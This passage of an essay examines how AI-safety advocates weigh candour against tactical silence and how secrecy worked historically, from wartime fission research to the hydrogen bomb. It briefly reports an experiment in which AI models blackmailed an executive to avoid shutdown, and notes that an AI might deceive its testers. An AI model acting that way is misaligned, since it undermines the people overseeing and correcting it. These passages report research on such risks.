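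Leahy and Alfour accused Paul Christiano, whose work had helped inspire the policies, of the "loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought the pair had misdescribed what their targets believed. Many of those targets expected other policies to bring the risk below 10% without a general stop. They also disagreed about what to pause, since halting the largest training runs would not stop chip production or research on better methods.

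If Greenblatt was right, many of the accused had no wish to stop everything, so they weren't hiding one. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, showed how easily people could clear up the confusion by saying that he would "absolutely press" a button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, though he saw no great need for everyone to make such statements. Another commenter, comparing AI with climate change, thought that scientists had helped by saying that warming was real but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. On that view, experts should be open about the danger but needn't endorse a remedy they doubt.

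The definition of lying was too broad as well. One reader noted that people who don't mention taking a weekly iron supplement leave their friends with a false belief, yet nobody would call them liars. Their friends have no use for the fact, but a minister deciding whether to regulate AI can use the knowledge that an adviser expects a catastrophe. The definition should therefore be narrower, but still cover an adviser who withholds that expectation.

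Campaigners can also discourage candour. Control AI, a group that opposed responsible scaling policies, sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. The group had been anonymous until shortly before, when its website named an employee of Conjecture as its director. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, thought the video was an attack on him, while others thought it quoted him fairly. Another critic worried that if campaigners used Amodei's frank statements about extinction against his company's safety policy, other company heads would learn to say less. The reply was that people who put the whole world at risk should say how much risk they see, even if it hurts them. They do seem to have that duty, but they still have an incentive to say less.

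### The view from Washington

Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in or near AI policy while evaluating grants, agreed with most of the post but described the behaviour more gently. He thought many of these people said things they believed but left out other things that would damage their credibility. Typically, someone would argue for regulation because AI might help terrorists make biological weapons. They usually believed this, but might be much more worried about AI taking over.

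Silence is harder to defend when somebody asks directly. In a US Senate hearing, a senator asked a panel about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arise. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, replied that he didn't know. Some forum members thought he was concealing serious worries. One who watched the recording answered that the question had ended by asking about timing, which Matheny could reasonably be uncertain about. Another pointed out that the two previous witnesses had addressed the apocalyptic part, and thought Matheny had avoided it without lying. Nobody in the forum discussion had evidence of what Matheny privately believed, and his answer may simply have been true.

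*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Oliver Habryka and Olivia Jimenez, 2023), published soon afterwards, gives the most useful account of the pressures. Habryka ran LessWrong, and Jimenez had worked at Conjecture for about six months. She used to make much the same complaint as Conjecture's leaders, but had grown more sympathetic to policy staff after moving to Washington. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after the person mentioned extinction risk. She also found that explaining an AI takeover took too long for most meetings, so she was tempted to mention it briefly and talk about terrorists and cyberattacks.

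Jimenez still thought the usual message misled people. An adviser who talks about balancing innovation with safety doesn't sound like somebody who thinks everyone might die, and officials may reasonably infer that nothing drastic is necessary. She doubted that the government offices mentioning catastrophic risk in press releases had really taken in a 10% chance of it. But she didn't want advisers to sound gravely worried in every meeting, because some would be laughed at and dismissed.

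Habryka accepted that extinction was hard to explain, but he objected to people in Washington who recruited friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, into important posts and asked them to play down the connection. He thought the movement had forfeited the right to such discretion in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud. FTX's founder had been one of the movement's main donors and had lobbied hard in Washington. Habryka feared that if officials discovered a hidden network of people with shared beliefs, they would respond with a purge like those of the McCarthy era because they could not tell who belonged to it.

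Habryka and Jimenez disagreed about how much people would have achieved by speaking openly sooner. Habryka said that for about five years people in AI governance had been the loudest in telling others not to discuss extinction in public. In his account, some people ignored this advice after FTX collapsed, and their open letters and articles of 2023 were what moved policy. He acknowledged that the release of ChatGPT might explain the change instead. Jimenez doubted that people could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without provoking the reaction they feared. FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released in the same month, November 2022, so the timing can't show which explanation is right.

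Habryka revealed that Alfour had once asked him to delete comments critical of OpenAI from LessWrong, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy harder. The two later discussed the request openly in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. The request shows that even a committed advocate of openness can find tactical silence reasonable when a relationship is at stake, though it doesn't refute the case for candour.

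### Testing candour on politicians

By 2025 advocates of candour had more evidence to cite. Nate Soares, who had announced MIRI's secrecy policy seven years earlier, urged people to state their real fears "loudly and often", especially in policy work. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner at which his companions told an elected official that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares and Yudkowsky had also asked seven national security professionals to endorse their blunt book about extinction, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. Soares couldn't share all the details of such dinners, so readers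 can't check part of his evidence.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry because it contained no plain statement that AI could kill everyone. One critic answered that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that improvements in AI explained almost all of the shift in opinion in Washington. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate. That is a reasonable goal, but a legislator who wants a law this year may have good reason to reject it.

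Alfour described a more direct test in *The Spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Advisers had told the ControlAI campaign that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction and binding rules, but he reported that it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112. According to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), the campaign asked for public support because a signature shows other lawmakers that the signatory understands the issue and cares about it, which helps to create common knowledge.

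A critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 lawmakers, about 5% of the chamber. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic searched for statements by five of the 35 and found that just one had spoken about superintelligence. So the campaign disproved the warning that lawmakers would refuse to listen, at least by 2024, when the briefings began, but it didn't show that blunt talk produces laws or works better than quieter lobbying. In the United States, *Best practices already exist* (2026) reports that 39 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. They were almost evenly divided between the parties.

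Ordinary voters may respond differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction moved them least. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also favours involving the public but would start with harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. An honest campaigner can accept these arguments about what to mention first. She can open with jobs because her listeners care about them, as long as she believes what she says and doesn't hide her greater fear when asked.

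## The case for fitting the message to the setting

A campaigner who opens with jobs and leaves extinction for the follow-up questions is fitting the message to the audience. Some people think all discussion of AI strategy should work this way. They believe people can publish some claims on their own, but should publish others only with the context needed to understand them, and should save a few for settings where listeners can ask questions.

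The researcher with the two techniques could put her probabilities on a public website. She could write a long essay on why she thinks AI is dangerous but refuse to reduce it to a slogan, and she could show her argument about the techniques only to colleagues who can question it. Advocates of secrecy worry mainly about people who will understand a claim and misuse it, while people in the middle also worry about what listeners will do if they understand only part of it.

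### How a warning can become a reason to race

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in detail in 2023. He wanted many more people to understand the dangers of advanced AI, and thought almost anyone could help by talking to friends or writing for an audience they knew. But he described how such efforts can backfire.

Suppose you want a friend to worry about AI. You have to convince him that AI could become extremely powerful within his lifetime, and that rushing to build it could be disastrous. He won't worry about rushing until he believes AI could be that powerful, so you start with its power, which is also much easier to understand. He accepts that part but never quite takes in the danger of rushing, and decides that his own country should build powerful AI before anyone else does.

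Karnofsky would say that the friend has adopted the "competition frame", in which the main question is whether the right or the wrong people build powerful AI first. People who see it this way want more investment and faster progress. In the "caution frame", the main worry is that a race could leave everyone worse off, because AI might defeat humanity or because people would rush to lock in their own values. That worry leads people to discourage investment and try to build trust between rival powers. Karnofsky saw some truth in both frames but expected people to overrate competition, especially in national security, where officials habitually think about staying ahead of other countries.

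Suppose a speech to 100 officials convinces 60 of them that AI will be powerful, but only 20 of those become cautious because they also see why haste would endanger their own country. The other 40 may want to race. Long conversations with 25 officials might produce 15 who are cautious and only three who want to race. If each official who wants to race does as much harm as a cautious one does good, the speech did harm overall and the conversations did good, even though the speech produced more cautious officials.

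Karnofsky said that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases but that he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check the claim. He didn't believe warnings about AI had done more harm than good overall, though he acknowledged that one could argue they had.

He was wary of people spreading either of two messages on its own. One is that powerful AI matters enormously and may arrive soon. The other is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how, or with only the dangers that are easiest to grasp. Both can make people want to build it first, the second because "dangerous" suggests "powerful". People with a vague idea of the danger may also relax too early. If all they know is that AI systems sometimes misbehave, they will think developers have solved the problem once the misbehaviour becomes rare.

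A date for transformative AI, given on its own, is a clear example of the first message. The advisers Jimenez met in Washington used something close to the second, talking about terrorists because an AI takeover took too long to explain. An official who hears only that AI could help terrorists has a reason to want his own side to control it, but no reason to think its AI might be a threat.

Karnofsky did want to spread some messages, including that AI could turn on the people who build it, in which case winning the race protects nobody. He also wanted people to know that an AI might deceive its testers, just as the cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping well. A system that behaves better after more training may be safer, or it may only be better at hiding bad behavior. Karnofsky also hoped people would think that developers should show a system is safe before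 releasing it, that alignment research is admirable work, that companies may need to put humanity ahead of their shareholders, and that the world isn't ready for what may be coming.

None of this explains how to build a more powerful AI, so even someone who worries about helping rival engineers could say most of it in public. Ruthenis gave nearly the opposite advice, wanting campaigners to stay vague about why AI is dangerous.

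Karnofsky's demanding test for success was whether listeners could "maintain a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth", which they can't do if they have only learned a phrase. He therefore preferred repeated conversations with people who already know the speaker to posts that go viral, though few ministers have time for that much conversation. The test is good at identifying shallow agreement, but it doesn't guarantee caution, because a general who has mastered every argument may still conclude that a rival will never stop and that his own country must race.

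Some readers criticized Karnofsky's own essay, which recommends detailed discussion. One complained that it relied on five or ten other essays, and that so much required reading can deter people from criticizing bad ideas. Another noted that he didn't answer comments. Karnofsky agreed that he seldom took part and said he had put off replying for months.

### Why questions help even when nothing is secret

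Effective altruists had already had a similar argument about publicising their own movement. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism compared ways of spreading an idea by their fidelity, meaning how accurately the idea survives. Vaughan began with the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line until it comes out garbled. If they forwarded it by email instead, the last player would receive an exact copy.

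Vaughan judged a medium by how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it allows, whether it puts people in a mood to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust the message after seeing how they react. A political quarrel on Twitter fails on all four criteria, while a long personal conversation does well on them.

The movement had learned this from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its supporters had explained the idea in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, with qualifications about who would otherwise take the job and what else one could do. The press turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan feared that people who first hear a crude version of an idea may come to dislike it and be harder to persuade later. The Centre shifted its effort from mass media to books, podcasts and conferences.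 The Centre's *Models of Community Building* presents the fidelity model as one of several simple models, each of which leaves out important issues.

How faithfully a message is passed on and whether listeners can ask questions are both separate from whether it is secret. A public book can preserve every qualification, while a private rumour among trusted friends may lose them all. But a writer can guard only against the misreadings she expects, whereas a speaker in the room can respond immediately if an official says "then we must get there first". Specialists in warning the public about other dangers take a similar view. The US National Academy of Sciences defined risk communication as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion".

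Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same thinking to a forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She had built a model of how much computing power developers would need to train transformative AI and when they could afford it. She put the draft online for comment but asked people not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

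Anyone could open Cotra's draft and the model's code, so she wasn't trying to keep anything secret. She explained that many of the numbers were still changing, that the report might contain mistakes, and that its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view. Those are reasons not to spread the graphs alone, because people who saw only a graph wouldn't see the warnings.

A comment under her post shows how much a single number leaves out. The commenter, who thought the report was the best thing anyone had written on timelines, complained that people treated it as one more forecast to average with others. If Cotra's model gave one date and the trend in economic growth gave another, they took the midpoint. The commenter wanted them to put their own assumptions into her model instead. Someone who expects a shortage of training data can enter slower progress and get a later date.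 People who have only seen the graph can't do this, and don't know which assumption they disagree with.

### Publishing the date and part of the argument

Ngo's plan for publishing probabilities without the technical arguments depends on separating two kinds of reason. The researcher with the two techniques has inside-view reasons, which come from the details of the technology, and outside-view reasons, which come from base rates and comparisons. Ngo suggested that such a forecaster publish her full range of probabilities, say how much of it rests on each kind of reason, and explain only the outside-view reasons. He thought saying how much rests on each kind would do very little harm. Explaining the outside-view reasons might do some harm, because people who understand AI better may also get better at building it.

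Suppose the researcher's outside-view reasons, such as how long earlier technologies took, suggest a 10% chance of transformative AI within five years. Her argument about the two techniques suggests 70%. She gives each half the weight and arrives at 40%. She then publishes the 40%, the even split and her reasons for the 10%. A reader can easily work out the number she left out:

(40% − 0.5 × 10%) ÷ 0.5 = 70%

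The reader now knows how strongly her secret reasons point to an early date, but not what they are. If she had kept the split secret too, the reader could still work out that her secret reasons carry at least a third of the weight, because even reasons that made her certain of an early date would need that much weight to raise 10% to 40%.

This helps people who trust her only partly. A reader who gives her secret reasons a quarter of the weight, rather than half, gets 25% (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10%). If she had published only the 40%, he would have had to guess how far to discount it, and if she had published nothing, he might have stayed at 10%. But he still can't tell whether the 70% comes from a good argument or a bad hunch, so Ngo's proposal addresses only part of Taylor's complaint about secret reasons.

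Rivals can take the gap, like any near date announced for secret reasons, as a hint that there is something to find, and they learn more each time she revises her forecast. Suppose she raises it to 50% the following spring and changes nothing else. Her secret estimate must have risen from 70% to 90%, so a rival might search what her field published that winter. She could make this harder by rounding her numbers and updating on a fixed date each year, but her forecast would then be less useful to everyone else.

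Ngo's proposal also conflicts with Karnofsky's advice, because it has the researcher announce that AI may be near, which is the kind of message Karnofsky thought risky by itself. She can follow both if she also explains the danger properly, because Ngo wanted to withhold details about how people might build AI, while Karnofsky wanted to publicise details about how it might go wrong. Even with that explanation, many readers will remember only when AI might arrive.

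### Turning judgement into rules

This leaves a lot to individual judgement. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, said it was unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve these problems alone. Some organisations might have private policies, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them. She asked what criteria researchers should use to decide whether to publish a result, and where they could go for advice. She also asked who should see a result that was too dangerous to publish, and whether anyone should test it in secret. She had no firm answers and hoped to start a debate.

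One person replied that there are options between secrecy and publicity. Most AI papers get little attention because so many appear, so researchers could publish a slightly risky result as an ordinary paper and not promote it. Colleagues could then find and criticise it, and the researchers would avoid most of the attention hazard.

Another commenter proposed a rule based on a simple model in which safety and capability each have to reach some unknown level, and the outcome depends on which gets there first. Under this model, researchers should publish a result if its ratio of safety to capability is higher than that of other people's research. Kosoy pointed out that this rule can go wrong for a group whose work is usually much safer than average. Suppose the rest of the field produces 10 units of safety and 100 of capability, and a careful group produces 5 and 1, for a combined ratio of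 0.149. The group then finds a result worth 1.2 units of safety and 10 of capability. The result's ratio of 0.12 is higher than the rest of the field's 0.10, so the rule favours publishing, but publishing would lower the combined ratio to 0.146.

Kosoy herself suggested scoring results by how practical and surprising they are, and by how much they contribute to something transformative AI still lacks. To use such a scale, researchers would need a list of what AI still lacks, and Kosoy realised that publishing the list might itself be dangerous. But keeping it secret would make it much harder to debate the rules or persuade others to adopt them. Rules about timelines have the same problem, since a list of technical arguments nobody should mention would be very useful to the engineer.

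The policy Conjecture posted in 2022 came closest to a working answer. It required the company's staff to label every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with certain groups, such as another safety organisation. A coordinator, at first the chief executive, Connor Leahy, knew about every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal.

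Releasing information was deliberately harder. A secret project could become merely private only if everyone on it and the coordinator agreed. To make a private project public, its members had to agree unanimously and win the support of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

Conjecture justified the short lists with arithmetic. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is only 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. By the same calculation, five people at 95% each have a 77% chance. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it explains why Conjecture didn't trust its whole staff with every secret. The company also admitted that secrecy has a big drawback, because most ideas aren't solutions and are useful only for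 helping other people think.

The policy covered only information that could make AI more capable, and explicitly excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation. It would have let the researcher publish her date, but not explain the two techniques. She couldn't even have revealed that she was interested in combining them, because Conjecture treated interest in a published technique for training AI faster as dangerous information. Such interest is strategic information in Krakovna's sense, and Conjecture wanted to hide it because it pointed to something technical.

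The rules on honesty were harder to reconcile with each other. Employees who were asked directly were supposed to say that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. But they were also advised that it is usually easier and safer to avoid implying that there is anything to hide. An employee could follow both rules by changing the subject until somebody asked outright. Leahy and Alfour later criticised other people for doing roughly this with their views on policy.

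Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture later said that many had supported the policy in conversation but none had publicly committed to one like it. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* was still on the company's website in 2026, but that doesn't show anyone still followed it, and Leahy stepped down as chief executive that year. MIRI still keeps some work private but has not published a comparable procedure. There is little sign that any organisation was using detailed public rules like these in 2025 or 2026. Conjecture's rules never covered forecasts as such.

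### How selective messages look from outside

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity that aims to reduce suffering, feared that readers who expected the future to contain more bad than good might try to cause human extinction. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) asked writers to discuss practical ways of preventing suffering instead of saying that the future would be bad overall. They told writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader, consider how others might garble the message, and share risky material with researchers without putting it online.

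Nick Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) asked people who wrote about extinction to acknowledge, in return, that humanity might survive and still suffer terribly. Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, and MIRI, 80,000 Hours and other groups endorsed his guidelines, which he didn't intend to publish. Both documents told writers to put honesty or truth before cooperation if the two conflicted.

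The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), who had worked for EAF's research arm, thought the arrangement undermined open debate. EAF had shown him the guidelines in July 2019, the month Open Philanthropy awarded it $1 million. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson asked whether the money depended on the guidelines. EAF wouldn't answer, and Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. Knutsson acknowledged that he lacked conclusive evidence for everything that troubled him, and nothing he published shows that Open Philanthropy paid for anyone's silence. But EAF's guidelines listed better access to large donors as one benefit of cooperating.

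A member of EAF's staff replied that most people they consulted had liked the guidelines, and EAF then published both documents. Much of the advice would have seemed ordinary in a public style guide. It looked manipulative largely because its authors had kept it from the readers it was supposed to protect, and because money was involved. Conjecture avoided some of this suspicion by publishing its rules, so outsiders at least knew what kinds of things it would hide.

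Critics can make a similar charge against a whole movement. Vaughan blamed the medium for outsiders' belief that effective altruism was only about giving to well-tested charities, but Mollie Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), blamed the movement, arguing that it had long talked to the public about poverty while its core members discussed AI and extinction among themselves. 80,000 Hours had openly ranked AI among the world's most pressing problems for years, but newcomers who joined to fight poverty could still feel misled when they found out.

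Even a true and public result can look staged if people learn why someone produced it. In 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI models, acting as assistants in a fictional company, threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers" that was visceral enough to affect them. This needn't be deceptive, because scientists often design demonstrations to make a real danger easy to see. But a legislator who hears about the blackmail should also hear that researchers built the situation to test for it, because otherwise an opponent who points this out could make the whole warning sound like a trick.

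### Simplified versions spread anyway

Cotra could only ask people not to spread her conclusions without the context. More than a hundred later forum posts link to her draft, and many discuss it at length. But when she published an update to her personal timelines in August 2022, another post appeared within an hour under the title "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040". The post didn't violate her request, which covered only the 2020 draft. Its title was also fair, in that those were roughly the years by which she gave transformative AI an even chance, but it reduced two wide ranges of probability to two dates.

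Authors have even less control over the press. In the comments on Leahy and Alfour's essay, Eli Tyre noted that editors often choose the headline, so a careful article can appear under a crude one.

*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, an essay by someone who had advised politicians on social media, takes this as a reason to use social media. Its author agreed that ideas should spread mainly through long conversations and books. But if an organisation avoids social media, people there will learn its ideas from whoever does post, including opponents and clumsy supporters, and the organisation will find it hard to correct the impressions they leave. The author compared this to meeting a stranger who has already heard about you and expects a slightly different person. The discussion under the essay also produced a useful rule for anyone who tailors messages, which is to post only what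 they would be happy to see above their name on a ballot paper.

Vaughan later conceded that some misunderstandings are less harmful than others, and thought people could worry less about fidelity when promoting effective giving. The case for care is stronger with AI, because a minister who misunderstands a warning might fund a race, while a donor who misunderstands effective giving might choose a worse charity. By 2022, however, even the Centre was planning more proactive publicity. In *EA will likely get more attention soon*, its staff and staff from two other organisations set out such plans because they expected much more attention whether they sought it or not.

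If a short version of a researcher's message will spread anyway, she would do better to write it herself. "Transformative AI may be five years away" encourages people to race. "AI that could turn on its own makers may be five years away" is nearly as short, and a journalist would have to cut words from the middle of the sentence to remove the warning.

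## Does withholding work? Fission, the hydrogen bomb and mirror bacteria

Keeping a dangerous idea private helps only if it stays private for long enough to matter. From 1939, physicists tried to keep findings about nuclear fission private, and the US government later tried to do the same with the hydrogen bomb. In 2024 a group of biologists kept quiet for some months about the catastrophe that mirror bacteria might cause, then announced it. The results depended on how many people had to stay silent, how hard it was for others to make the same discovery, what rivals learned from the silence, and who gained once the information came out.

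### Szilard's campaign

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split other nuclei in a chain reaction that could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. The historian Spencer Weart (1976) describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had patented it.

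Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that each fission released about two neutrons, just enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to.

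Szilard's friends then telegraphed the Paris team of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, which was doing the same experiment. They suggested that physicists still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals wait to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

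Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. He believed in open science, and his team feared that if they waited, somebody else would publish first and they would lose funding for nuclear power. They had heard about the plan only from two refugees, not from Fermi or Bohr. They also expected Germany to get the manuscripts, and an American news release had wrongly suggested that their main result was already out. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. One of these physicists warned the British government, and German scientists wrote separately to Germany's education ministry and War Office.

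Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this experiment, so very few people had to agree, but one team's refusal still defeated the plan. The general idea of a bomb was already common knowledge, according to *Nuclear Fission*, a 1986 history of the reaction to the discovery. Szilard was trying to keep a technical result secret, and governments began to act when that result made the public speculation believable.

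### Secrecy that held

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld a paper he had written on reactors. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications that would have established their reputations. The government committee on uranium did little, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

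In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded Turner to hold the paper back. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process. Weart found that they had not seen its connection with fission. Anyone organising silence has to tell more people what to hide, because people can't keep a secret if they don't know it is one. Vanessa Kosoy faced the same problem when she considered listing what AI still lacked.

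The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, as German troops were overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee. The committee would show the sensitive ones to a few researchers, and the journals would eventually publish them with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement. *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024). Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he could work through a few journals, and partly because almost everyone now feared the same enemy.

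### What the graphite secret was worth

The best-known result that the Americans withheld was about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor using natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Heavy water works well but was scarce, while graphite was much easier to get. In April 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him to keep quiet.

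In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany gave up on graphite and chose heavy water, but never had enough of it. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, says Bothe's experiment had "profound consequences". Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

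Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, dispute this using German wartime reports. Physicists measure carbon's absorption of neutrons in millibarns, a unit for the size of the target that each nucleus presents to a neutron. The Germans calculated that they could tolerate at most 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's figure for pure carbon was 7.5, give or take 1, so graphite looked marginal at best. Fermi's 1940 figure was 3.0, very close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think he reached it by mistake. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

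Germany's main problem was impure graphite. After correcting the wartime measurements, Park and colleagues estimate that the German material contained nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity, mostly boron, as the best American graphite. Another German physicist detected the boron within months, and an army review in February 1942 acknowledged it but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave its processing the highest wartime priority, while Germany was severely short of coke of any kind.

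The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon works, but they would still have had to get some. They might have looked harder for it in 1940, so keeping the figure secret may have had some value, though probably much less than the usual story suggests. Secrecy also hindered the Germans' own work, because the army sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never saw his colleague's boron results directly.

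### What Flyorov noticed

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had co-discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, so he rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. That April he urged Stalin in a letter to restart Soviet nuclear research.

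This is the standard example of silence giving a secret away, but Flyorov's letter may have mattered less than popular accounts suggest. The Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bombs, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that it was not clear the letter alone would have made a difference.

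Soviet officials also had better evidence than missing papers. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), with a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that in October 1941 a spy delivered a secret British report on how to build an atomic bomb. Officials did nothing with it at first, because the Germans were approaching Moscow and the secret police chief suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin ordered research to resume, but he began a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

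Flyorov's reasoning was therefore good, but it probably had little effect. He could infer only that the Americans were working on a bomb, not how they would build it. He could notice the silence because he was an expert in a field whose researchers had been publishing rapidly and then suddenly stopped. German physicists could have noticed the same thing, but when Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

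Secrecy about technique had another weakness, which was that good physicists could work out a secret result from a published method. In 1940 Peierls published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. He and Otto Frisch then used it to show that a bomb would need only kilograms of the right kind of uranium, not tons. Their result stayed secret, but Holloway says two Soviet physicists started from the same paper and worked out a figure of ten kilograms in 1941.

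### How the hydrogen bomb stayed secret

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. The difficulty was getting the fission explosion to ignite the fusion stage properly. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable way in 1951, and Soviet designers reached their own version in early 1954.

By then the Soviets had known part of the answer for years. Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, explains that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel. But Soviet scientists didn't see how important it was, and neither did the Americans until 1951. If a rival doesn't know which problem an idea solves, the idea can therefore be less useful to them than Bostrom's term "idea hazard" suggests. An outsider who reads about the researcher's two techniques may also miss their importance,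 unless the researcher explains why combining them matters.

News about American intentions had a quicker effect. President Truman's 1950 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and the American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. Soviet secrecy had a similar effect in Washington. The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the first Soviet test in August 1953, so it assumed that Moscow was working as hard as it could. The Soviet Union likewise assumed that the Space Shuttle was a threat when it lacked an explanation for it.

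### The Progressive case

By the late 1970s five countries had hydrogen bombs, but nobody had published a description of how they worked. Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot who campaigned against nuclear weapons, set out to write one for a small political magazine, The Progressive (1979). He wanted to show that secrecy greatly hindered public debate while doing little to stop other countries from building the bomb. A congressman had recently sent the Department of Energy a list of questions about why it expected to run short of plutonium for weapons, and the department replied that most of the answers were secret and that it had classified his questions.

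Morland had taken only a few science courses at university and had no access to classified documents. He spent six months reading books, recruitment brochures and environmental reports, visiting weapons factories and interviewing people who worked in the industry. A student at the University of Alabama gave him an important clue, having heard from friends at the Oak Ridge weapons plant that the secret lay in reflecting radiation. Thousands of people had to keep this secret, and some of them had evidently talked about it.

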